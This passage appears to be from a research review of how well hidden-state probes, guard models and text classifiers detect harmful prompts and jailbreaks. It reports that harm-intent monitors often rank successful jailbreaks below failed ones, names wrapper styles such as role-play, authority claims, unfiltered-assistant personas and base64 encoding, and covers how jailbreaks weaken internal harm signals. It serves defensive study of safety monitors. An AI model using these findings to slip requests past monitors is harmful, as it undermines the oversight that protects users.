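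The probe's score on each dataset comes from a round in which it had not trained on that dataset. For each rival, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that both flagged the same share of benign prompts. The table gives the share of malicious prompts that each caught.

| Classifier | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
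| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Fomin writes that the probe leads all three rivals on indirect injections, but at PromptGuard 2's strict operating point, it caught only about half as many as PromptGuard 2 did. The probe did better than Llama Guard on every kind of attack except direct harmful requests, where it was 33.5 points behind. Those requests are the most relevant to refusal, because developers train models to refuse them.

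This comparison uses the same test prompts and false alarm rate throughout, but the training data and the task differ. Llama Guard scores low on injections mainly because Meta built it for something else. The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B keeps the model fixed and changes only how an answer is obtained from it, but the result depends on how the question is worded. In a separate test of four wordings, the model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts.

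Guard models can lose accuracy on new data too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell by only 6.3 percentage points. Qwen3Guard's training data may have overlapped with the public benchmarks, which could explain its larger drop. A guard model's published score may therefore be inflated in the same way as a probe's cross-validation score.

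### Holding the base model fixed

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, removed one difference between probes and guards by starting both from the same base model. Their classifier, SIREN, averages the hidden states over all tokens at each layer and fits a linear probe to the result. It keeps the values that each layer's probe weights most heavily and feeds them all to a small neural network. The table shows average F1 scores on seven safety benchmarks, some of which contain model responses as well as prompts.

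| Base model | SIREN | Guard built on the same base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on about 237,000 examples from the training portions of these seven benchmarks but used the guards as released. SIREN could therefore learn how each benchmark defines harm, while the guards had to apply their developers' definitions. An ordinary linear probe on a single layer of Qwen3 4B had the same advantage as SIREN but reached an F1 of only about 79, below the guard's 83.4.

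SIREN also did better on a benchmark it wasn't trained on, made up of reasoning that models wrote in response to harmful prompts. For the larger models, its F1 was 11.2 points higher on average. This is better evidence that it generalises, although the task was to detect harm in text a model had already written.

Another experiment by Jiao and colleagues suggests that the hidden states of a general-purpose model have no special advantage for detecting harm. When they trained SIREN on the hidden states of the guards themselves, the average F1 was 87.6 for Qwen3Guard 4B and 87.1 for Llama Guard 3 8B, slightly higher than with the corresponding base models. Guards' hidden states are excellent for this purpose, even though they can't be used to predict how a guard would respond to a request, because guards never answer users' requests.

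Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, come closer to comparing a probe and a guard trained on the same data. They trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B with WildGuardMix, whose creators also used it to train WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters. Their most flexible probe has 35 million trainable weights and learns which tokens and layers to use. On the test portion of WildGuardMix, its F1 was 88.6 and WildGuard's was 88.9. On ToxicChat, which the probe was not trained on, the probe scored 72.9 and WildGuard 70.8. WildGuard's ToxicChat score comes from an earlier paper, so a difference of two points means little.

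The choice of probe mattered much more. A simple probe that pools the hidden states without learning which ones matter scored 82.8 on WildGuardMix, only six points below the flexible probe, but 53.3 on ToxicChat, almost 20 points below it. The same hidden states can therefore look much better or much worse than a text classifier under distribution shift, depending on the probe.

### Probes in deployed systems

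*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper compares a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate language models fine-tuned as classifiers, one Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other an internal model about a third of its size.

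The comparison is unusually well controlled. All three classifiers were trained on the same set of conversations, although the probe used only about a quarter of it. Each had a threshold that flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. The test set contained about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attempts were not in the training data. An attack counted as successful if it produced a harmful response and the classifier never flagged the conversation.

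The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller classifier and nearly matched Claude Haiku 4.5. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Setting equal false-alarm rates on ordinary chats therefore did not make them equal on the topics most likely to cause trouble.

Combining the probe with Claude Haiku 4.5 worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers. The scores of the probe and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also less closely correlated than those of the two fine-tuned classifiers. This may be because the target's hidden states contain information that a separate model reading the text misses, or because the probe uses a different and larger model. Comparing the probe with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 would have helped to separate these explanations. Cunningham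 and colleagues trained such a classifier and used its judgements as labels for the probe, but did not include it as a baseline.

The classifiers also process the response as the target model generates it, so they can detect that the model has started to comply. This is easier than predicting from the prompt that it will. The test used new attackers but kept the same topic and similar instructions, so it differed less from the training data than a new dataset would.

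*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests probes that use only the input to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Every test set differed in some way from the training data. The best probes classified the inputs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. These two models were given instructions but no training on the task, so they are a weaker baseline than Anthropic's fine-tuned classifiers.

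Earlier types of probe failed when Kramár and colleagues moved from short inputs to long ones. For example, a probe that averages its scores over all tokens gives 50 harmful tokens half of the total weight in a 100-token prompt, but only 0.5% in a 10,000-token prompt. Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution. The failure came from how the probe combined the hidden states, so it doesn't show that the states lacked the information.

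### From guard models to sentence embeddings

A guard model has one advantage over a frozen sentence embedding, because fine-tuning adapts the guard's whole network to the task. Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly improved BERT's detection of jailbreaks. But a released guard was trained on its developer's data and definition of harm, whereas an embedding classifier could be trained on the same labels as the probe. Comparing a probe with Llama Guard therefore does not show whether the probe would outperform a classifier built on sentence embeddings.

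We can't tell from scores in separate experiments whether hidden states or external embeddings work better on unseen datasets. Galinkin and Sablotny's embedding classifier did far worse on ToxicChat than Meyoyan and Del Corro's best probe, but the classifier was meant to detect only jailbreaks, while the probe was meant to detect toxic prompts in general, and the two were trained on different data. A fair test would train both kinds of classifier on the same datasets and test them on the same held-out dataset each time.

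## A score for harmful intent can rank successful jailbreaks last

A classifier can detect harmful prompts well, even on unseen datasets, and still miss the ones the target model would answer. Luo and colleagues tested for this problem by checking how a score trained on labels for harmful intent ranked successful jailbreaks against failed ones.

### Matched prompts with real responses

The test uses 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from JailbreakBench, a public set of requests. Each goal appears once on its own and once in a wrapper, for 400 prompts in total. There are five fixed wrapper templates: a role-play, a claim of authority, a simulated assistant without filters, an answer that has already begun, and a research pretext. Each template wraps 20 harmful and 20 benign goals, so a classifier can't detect harm by recognising the wrapper.

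The main target model was Llama 3.1 8B. It generated its response to each harmful prompt by taking the most likely token at every step, and Llama Guard 3 classified the response as harmful or not.

### What the score measures

The score uses the target model's attention weights rather than a probe on its hidden states. Attention weights determine how much one token draws on each earlier token. Every layer of a transformer computes several sets of these weights in parallel, one per attention head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

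Luo and colleagues insert three artificial token vectors before the user's message and measure how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to them. For head *h* in layer *ℓ*, the measurement is

$$z_{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \in P} A^{\ell,h}_{qj},$$

where *q* is the last token, *P* is the set of three inserted positions and *A* is an attention weight. XGBoost then converts the measurements from 20 heads into a score between 0 and 1. It trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and on no jailbreak outcomes.

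The inserted vectors provide a fixed place to measure. Other attention-based detectors use positions that depend on the prompt, so a wrapper changes both the text and the positions measured. The vectors are present only for scoring, and the target model generated its responses without them.

Attention weights depend on hidden states, but 20 sums of weights contain far less information than a full vector of 4,096 numbers, so the result may not apply to probes. Luo and colleagues also tested a score that is closer to a probe. At each layer, it measures how strongly the model's internal state favours eight words typical of refusals over six typical of agreement. A classifier trained on BeaverTails then combines the measurements from all the layers.

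### Successful attacks get lower scores

Wrapping the harmful requests raised the share of harmful responses from 5% to 27%. It also made the requests harder to distinguish from benign ones, lowering the AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, the AUROC for outcome was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), meaning that a successful attack scored higher than a failed one in only 22% of pairs.

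The table compares this score with the alternatives.

| Score | Intent, plain prompts | Intent, wrapped prompts | Outcome, wrapped harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to learned vectors | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to inserted rare tokens | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention with nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the system prompt | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
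| Refusal words at each layer | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the prompt | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

All five internal scores, including the one based on refusal words, rank successful attacks below failed ones. Llama Guard's AUROC of 0.507 comes almost entirely from ties, which is why it seems not to show the same reversal. A yes-or-no flag that caught 99 of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, missing only one failed attack, would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (1 − 72/73)/2, or 0.507. To match Llama Guard's 0.840 for intent, the same flag would also have to mark about 31 of the 100 wrapped benign prompts as unsafe.

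A score can detect harmful intent and still reverse the outcomes because the AUROC for intent is an average over all harmful prompts. With 27 successful and 73 failed attacks,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{intent}} = 0.27\,a_{\text{success}} + 0.73\,a_{\text{failure}},$$

where each *a* is the chance that an attack of that kind scores higher than a benign prompt. If *a* were 0.88 for failed attacks and 0.60 for successful ones, the average would still be about 0.80. Failed attacks dominate the average, so the figure can look good even when the score barely separates successful attacks from benign prompts.

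Luo and colleagues report that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful prompts by about 0.22 and raised that of benign prompts by about 0.03. The reversal was present even without wrapping, with an AUROC for outcome of 0.128 on the plain harmful prompts, although only five of those succeeded. Differences between templates don't fully explain it. After Luo and colleagues adjusted for each template's average, the AUROC was still below 0.5, at 0.333, and successful attacks had the lower average score under all five templates. Three of the templates produced only two successes each, so the evidence within templates is limited.

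A longer prompt also leaves less attention for any fixed position. When Luo and colleagues added the wrappers, the share of attention on the part of the prompt before the user's message fell from 38% to 23%. After they corrected for this and retrained the classifier, the AUROC for outcome was 0.351, with an interval still entirely below 0.5. The drop in attention may therefore explain part of the reversal, but not all of it.

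An AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success is equivalent to 0.780 for predicting failure, so the score predicts the outcome among harmful prompts. Higher scores mean the target model is more likely to refuse or otherwise not produce harmful content. But a developer can't fix the filter by reversing the score, because the filter would then block benign prompts first.

### What this does to a filter

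Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to block 5% of benign prompts, and it blocked 5.7% of the benign prompts held out for testing. They then repeated the test with a target of 10%. The table shows each threshold's results on the 100 wrapped harmful prompts.

| Benign prompts blocked | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | Success rate among attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
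| 0% | 0 of 73 | 0 of 27 | 27% |
| 5.7% | 31 of 73 | 4 of 27 | 35% |
| 11.1% | 59 of 73 | 8 of 27 | 58% |

The filter is still better than no filter. At the first threshold, it cut successful attacks from 27 to 23, about 2.6 times the reduction from randomly blocking 5.7% of all prompts. But most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. An attack that gets past the filter is more likely to work than an average attack, so passing the filter is not evidence that the target model will refuse.

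The reversed ranking causes only part of the leakage. At the 5% threshold, Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of the leakage to requests the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, 23% to the general drop in scores from wrapping, and 24% to the reversal, which lets through about five extra successful jailbreaks. At the 10% threshold, the reversal's share rises to 53%.

### Other target models, attacks and judges

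The reversal also appeared with Qwen2.5 7B as the target, but not clearly with Mistral 7B. Luo and colleagues computed the score from each of the three models and tested each version against the outcomes of all three. The table's rows list the models used to compute the score, and its columns list the models that answered the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

| Source of the score | Llama's outcomes (27 successes) | Mistral's outcomes (70 successes) | Qwen's outcomes (10 successes) |
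|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
| Qwen | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |

All six intervals for Llama's and Qwen's outcomes lie entirely below 0.5, while the three for Mistral's include 0.5. Mistral had already given harmful answers to 68 of the 100 plain requests, so the wrappers had little resistance to overcome.

The table also shows no clear advantage to using the target model's own score. Qwen's score predicts Llama's outcomes, in reverse, at least as well as Llama's own score does, although the intervals overlap. The signal behind the reversal therefore doesn't seem specific to the target model, and may come mostly from wording that several models process in similar ways.

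The next test used seven stronger attacks on Llama. Most of them search for a prompt that works against a particular model. The table gives the success rate according to Llama Guard and the AUROC for predicting the outcome under two judges.

| Type of attack | Success rate | AUROC, Llama Guard labels | AUROC, Qwen3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many random variations of a prompt | 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
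| Many example exchanges before the request | 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| An optimised string of characters | 17% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| An automatically evolved wrapper | 34% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Rewriting with a branching search | 16% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Rewriting that reuses past strategies | 38% | 0.28 | 0.51 |

Six of these 14 values have intervals entirely below 0.5, and no interval lies entirely above it. The pooled AUROC was 0.313, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.422, so the score is unreliable for predicting success, but it doesn't reverse the ranking for every attack. The results aren't independent, because they use the same pool of 200 goals. Luo and colleagues estimate that these 14 results and the nine from the previous table together provide only as much evidence as about 2.5 independent tests.

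Changing the judge affects the main result less. Qwen3 counted 14 successes where Llama Guard counted 27, but the AUROC for outcome stayed at 0.220. A third judge labeled about 30% of outright refusals as successful attacks, so Luo and colleagues excluded it from their conclusions. No humans checked the labels.

Automated judges can disagree much more than this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks that put requests into less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, but 2.7% according to a Qwen3 judge. Classifiers trained on these two sets of labels would learn to predict very different things.

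### The same problem in hidden-state probes

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives more direct evidence about probes. It used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that differ in how openly they state their aim. Karne sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma 4 31B and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

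Karne then trained a linear probe to detect harmful prompts from the hidden state of the request's last token. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 67% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 21% of those it answered. The probe still looked good by the usual measure, AUROC, scoring 0.91 at separating the indirect requests from ordinary chats.

The probe usually scored refused requests higher than answered ones. It placed 67% of refused requests above the threshold and 79% of answered requests below it, so the refused request had the higher score in at least 0.67 × 0.79, or 53%, of all pairs of one refused and one answered request. The AUROC for predicting which requests the model would answer therefore can't be higher than 0.47, however well the probe ranked the remaining pairs. Luo and colleagues' result thus extends to at least one standard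 probe on hidden states, on a much larger model and with hundreds of answered requests.

Classifiers that read only the text have a similar weakness. All four guard models in Karne's study caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones. On the indirect versions, Qwen3Guard caught 55% of refused requests and 26% of answered ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 63% and 55%. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their bluntest form but answered in a softer one, the best guard missed 153, and the linear probe missed 270 despite having access to Gemma's hidden states.

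Different training data can reduce the problem. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each request, along with harmless requests that varied in the same way. On requests left out of training, it then caught 89% of the harmful ones that the target model answered, up from 24%. The training labels still recorded whether a request was harmful, not how the target model responded.

### Why successful attacks might look less harmful

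One possible explanation is that jailbreaks work partly by weakening the target model's internal signal of harm. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied this in seven chat models with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful questions. They rewrote each question into a harmless one with most of the same words. They then averaged the hidden states at the last token of the request, separately for the harmful and harmless questions, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for harm. Finally, they measured how closely the hidden states of other prompts aligned with this direction.

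In most of the models Ball and colleagues tested, successful jailbreaks were less aligned with the harm direction than the same requests without a jailbreak. This would explain why adding a jailbreak makes harmful intent harder to detect. It doesn't fully explain why successful attacks score lower than failed ones, because they measured this drop in alignment only in successful attacks. They also found no clear relationship between the size of the drop and an attack's success rate. Asking for the answer as a poem produced one of the largest drops but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. One role-play attack on Qwen1.5 14B produced a smaller drop and worked 96% of the time.

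A second experiment suggests that weakening the harm signal is only part of how jailbreaks work. Ball and colleagues computed the average change that each type of jailbreak makes to the hidden states. They then subtracted this change while the model processed other successful jailbreaks, and most stopped working. For Vicuna 13B, only 2.3% still succeeded on average. When they removed the harm direction from the change before subtracting it, 48% still succeeded. The same adjustment made little difference for MPT 7B, where the success rate rose from 4.5% to 6.6%.

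Other studies find that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal remains. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that successful attacks suppress some attention heads while others continue to respond to the harmful content. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers. Luo and colleagues similarly suggest that wrappers weaken the features a harm detector uses and separately change the processes that govern compliance, though their experiment doesn't test this.

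Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, offer a useful way to separate the possibilities. They describe a harm score from model *m* as a mixture,

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where *J* is a judgment of how harmful the request is, *P* is the model's plan to refuse, and *ε* is noise. The coefficients *a* and *b* set how much each part contributes. If the plan dominates, anything that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score, and successful attacks will rank low. Luo and colleagues measure attention from the last token before the response, a position where Mishra and colleagues found that hidden states follow the model's own refusal decision.

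The judgment alone could also produce a reversal, if softer wording makes a request look less harmful and makes the model more likely to answer. Karne's results fit this account, as does the fact that Qwen's score predicts Llama's outcomes, because Qwen's internal state can't contain Llama's plan. But the two models could have similar plans, since they were trained to refuse many of the same requests.

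### Training the same measurements on outcomes

The target model's internal measurements still contain information about success, despite the reversal. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention measurements, using labels for whether each attack had succeeded. With all versions of a goal kept in the same fold, its AUROC for outcome was 0.930 on the wrapped harmful prompts and 0.939 on all harmful prompts.

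The strongest baseline on these prompts, which Kirch and colleagues did not include in their experiments, used only each wrapper template's success rate. It reached an AUROC of about 0.77 on the wrapped prompts, 0.156 below the attention classifier. The measurements therefore seem to contain information about which goals will succeed within a template, but this conclusion depends on Llama Guard's labels. With the 14 successes that Qwen3 recognised, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.883, and the data were no longer sufficient to separate the effect of the goal from that of the template.

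When Luo and colleagues left one template out of training at a time, the AUROC was 0.875, with an interval of 0.800 to 0.939. Each goal appears in only one wrapper, so the wrapped test prompts had new goals as well as a new template. This AUROC looks much better than the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found across 35 attack methods, but the five templates are more alike, since all are short instructions in ordinary English that ask the model to set aside its usual behaviour. Two templates also account for 21 of the 27 successes, so the result depends heavily on them.

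The most relevant comparison with text uses 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, which vary much more than the templates. Of these prompts, 133 succeeded against Llama. The classifiers trained on outcomes used cross-validation within this set, so the test doesn't show whether a classifier trained on templates would transfer to more varied attacks.

| Classifier | Training labels | AUROC for outcome |
|---|---|---|
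| Attention measurements | Outcome | 0.725 |
| Word counts | Outcome | 0.651 |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the prompt | Harmful content | 0.625 |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the text is) | None | 0.487 |
| Attention measurements | Harmful intent | 0.359 |

Changing the classifier's labels made a far bigger difference than changing its inputs. The same attention measurements scored about 0.37 higher when the classifier was trained on outcomes instead of intent, but they beat weighted word counts by only about 0.08. The 95% interval for that margin is 0.016 to 0.139, so the advantage could be very small.

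Part of the margin may come from using different classifiers. The attention measurements went into a model that combines 200 decision trees, while the word counts went into logistic regression. Luo and colleagues didn't report how well word counts performed with the tree-based model.

The experiment also didn't test a sentence embedding, so it doesn't establish whether internal measurements predict outcomes better than embeddings do. An embedding classifier trained on these outcomes might well beat word counts. Llama Guard, which captures more of a prompt's meaning than word counts can, reached 0.625 without training on any outcomes. That figure may be slightly too high, because Llama Guard also judged the responses, and any mistakes it makes about a topic could affect both its prediction and the label.

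When an outcome-trained score blocked as many of the wrapped harmful prompts as the intent score did at the 5% threshold, 6% of the prompts it let through succeeded, compared with 35% for the intent score. That is about four successful attacks instead of 23. The test contained only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many benign ones the outcome-trained score would block. A classifier trained only to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones may not give benign prompts low scores.

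### What changes when the prompts change

Luo and colleagues also tested the intent score on new kinds of prompts, using labels that record harmful intent and a version of the score that uses every attention head instead of 20. They distinguished three problems that a single accuracy figure would combine. The score might no longer rank harmful prompts above benign ones, it might still rank them well but give misleading probabilities, or the old threshold might no longer separate them well.

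The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted probability of harm and the actual share of harmful prompts. If a classifier gives a group of prompts a probability of 0.8 and half of them are harmful, the gap for that group is 0.3. The last column uses a threshold refitted on labelled prompts of the new kind.

| Test prompts | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, original threshold | F1, refitted threshold |
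|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

On WildJailbreak, the AUROC fell by 0.135 but the F1 score at the original threshold fell by 0.366. The drop in F1 exaggerates the decline in performance because F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are. When Luo and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight, a threshold chosen on the original data reached an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796.

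A common repair for misleading probabilities is Platt scaling, which adjusts each predicted probability *p* using two numbers, *α* and *β*, fitted on labelled data:

$$p' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\right).$$

If *α* is positive, the order of the prompts stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. Luo and colleagues fitted the adjustment on the original data, where it reduced the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009. The same adjustment reduced the error on WildJailbreak from 0.366 to 0.146, but raised it on the English round trip from 0.041 to 0.171. A score can therefore be well calibrated on one kind of prompt and poorly calibrated on another, even when the ranking stays almost perfect.

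A threshold chosen from benign prompts alone can also fail. One set to flag 1% of benign prompts flagged only 0.2% of those in WildJailbreak. It caught 3% of the harmful prompts there, while a threshold fitted to WildJailbreak could have caught 25%. The benign prompts had changed too. They scored lower than the ones used to choose the threshold, so the filter flagged fewer prompts than the developer intended.

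The type of classifier mattered as much as some of these changes in the prompts. Logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and XGBoost all scored an AUROC of about 0.98 on the original data, but averaged 0.55, 0.64 and 0.75 on the same shifted tests. Those tests include Japanese translations, where all three ranked harmful prompts below benign ones. Luo and colleagues attribute that reversal to the translation software, which made the prompts unusually similar to one another. Still, the 0.20 gap between the best and worst classifiers, which used identical measurements, is larger than the margin between attention and word counts on WildJailbreak. As with Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes, an effect of the classifier could easily be mistaken for an effect of the source of the measurements.

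In the final test, Luo and colleagues encoded prompts in formats such as base64. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the score separated them from the benign ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of how evenly each prompt uses different characters reached at least 0.997 without a language model. When they encoded both classes, the score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, because the score had been detecting the encoding. A classifier built on sentence embeddings could also use the encoding to separate the prompts when only the harmful ones are encoded.

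## A model's own states against outside representations of the same prompt

On WildJailbreak, Luo and colleagues' internal measurements beat word counts by only a small margin, so a good sentence embedding might match them. A search found no experiments that compare hidden states with sentence embeddings as predictors of how a model responds to harmful requests, although some may exist. The comparisons it did find were for other predictions, such as whether a prompt is a jailbreak or whether a model answers a factual question correctly.

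### A comparison on jailbreak prompts

*JBShield* (2025) is the closest in subject matter. Its method detects jailbreak prompts by looking for certain concepts in the target model's internal representations. It had an average F1 score of 0.94 across five target models and nine kinds of attack. A simpler method, which compared the sentence embedding of each prompt with the average embeddings of benign and harmful examples, scored 0.62.

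This gap is poor evidence about which source predicts better, because the methods differ in more than their inputs. The embedding method compared each prompt with two averages instead of using a trained classifier. If half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, flagging every prompt would score 0.67, so 0.62 is a very weak baseline. Galinkin and Sablotny's trained classifiers reached about 0.83 with embeddings, though on different data. The embeddings in *JBShield* may have come from the target models and not from a separate encoder.

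### Predicting which questions a model gets right

Ashuach and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison, where the label is whether the target model answers a question correctly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B questions from three datasets that test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two that test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Each model always generated the most likely next token, so it has one fixed result per question.

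For each target model, the study trained the same kind of probe on the model's own hidden states, on those of the other two models, and on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It took the vectors at the question's last token from every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over these layers. If the embedding model was treated the same way, its score includes early layers, which are not normally used as sentence embeddings, and may slightly understate its performance.

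Across all the questions, probes on the target's own states had no reliable advantage. In mathematics, the embedding model and the other language models predicted the target's results as well as its own states did. On factual questions, the target's own states did slightly better than the embedding model, but for two of the three targets they only matched the best of the other language models. Gemma's own states had an advantage of about 0.02, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' results. Gemma may represent questions better, which would help in predicting any model's results.

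Much of what these probes detect is the topic of the question. Ashuach and colleagues listed each question's names and nouns in a sentence beginning "This text discusses" and trained probes on the target's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH. On GSM1K, the AUROC fell to about 0.49, because knowing that a word problem mentions a savings account doesn't help predict whether a model will solve it. Sentence embeddings represent topics well, so it makes sense that an embedding model nearly matched the target's own states on factual questions.

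### How agreement hides an advantage

Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. So if another model's hidden state perfectly revealed whether that model would answer correctly, a probe that predicted the same result for the target would be right about 80% of the time on factual questions, even if the hidden state contained no information specific to the target.

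This can hide a large difference between two sources. Suppose two language models respond the same way to 90% of prompts, and we predict the responses of one of them, the target, from its own hidden states and from sentence embeddings.

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Accuracy, own hidden states | Accuracy, sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Models disagree | 10% | 80% | 55% |
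| All | 100% | 96.2% | 93.7% |

The hidden states are 25 points more accurate on the prompts where the models disagree, but only 2.5 points more accurate overall. If *d* is the share of prompts where the models disagree, and each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the two sources, then

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = (1-d)\,\Delta_{\text{agree}} + d\,\Delta_{\text{disagree}}.$$

If the two predictors disagreed on 20% of prompts, the same 25-point difference on those prompts would add 5 points to overall accuracy. Even a smaller overall difference can matter. If the hidden states give 38 wrong predictions per 1,000 prompts and the embeddings give 63, overall accuracy differs by only 2.5 points, but the hidden states make about 40% fewer errors.

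AUROC can hide the difference even more, because it compares pairs of prompts. If the models disagree on 10% of the prompts in each class, only 1% of the pairs contain two such prompts, 18% contain one, and 81% contain none.

### Scoring only the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored each pair of probes only on the questions where the target and the other model had different results. These subsets contained 142 to 216 questions for GSM1K and 805 to 2,967 for the other datasets. They still trained the probes on all questions, including those where the models agreed. A probe trained only on the disagreements could do well by reversing the other model's signal, because on those questions the target succeeds exactly when the other model fails.

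The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with the target's own states than with those of the best other model. The results come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B. The figures for factual questions are averages over the three datasets.

| Target model | Factual, all questions | Factual, disagreements | Factual, disagreements, best layer | MATH, disagreements |
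|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.019 | +0.027 | +0.057 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.003 | +0.023 | +0.046 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.007 | +0.015 | +0.034 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.012 | +0.021 | −0.009 |

On factual questions, each of the four target models' own hidden states predict better than other models' states once the test contains only disagreements. In the main experiment, which did not include Qwen3 32B, this advantage was statistically significant for all nine combinations of model and dataset. It remained significant for seven of the nine when Qwen3 32B was added as a comparison model. Small neural networks gave similar results to linear probes.

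The advantage on factual questions also depends on the layer. It was about zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive somewhere around layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage reflects whether the model retrieves the relevant fact from memory. Two models can process the same question equally well and still differ in whether they learned the answer.

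In mathematics, the target's own states had no consistent advantage at any depth. On MATH, the difference stayed close to zero, and on GSM1K the other models' states usually predicted better. This is probably because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure, which any capable model can detect. The GSM1K result is less certain because there were so few disagreements.

### How large the advantage is

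Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the target's own states close:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}.$$

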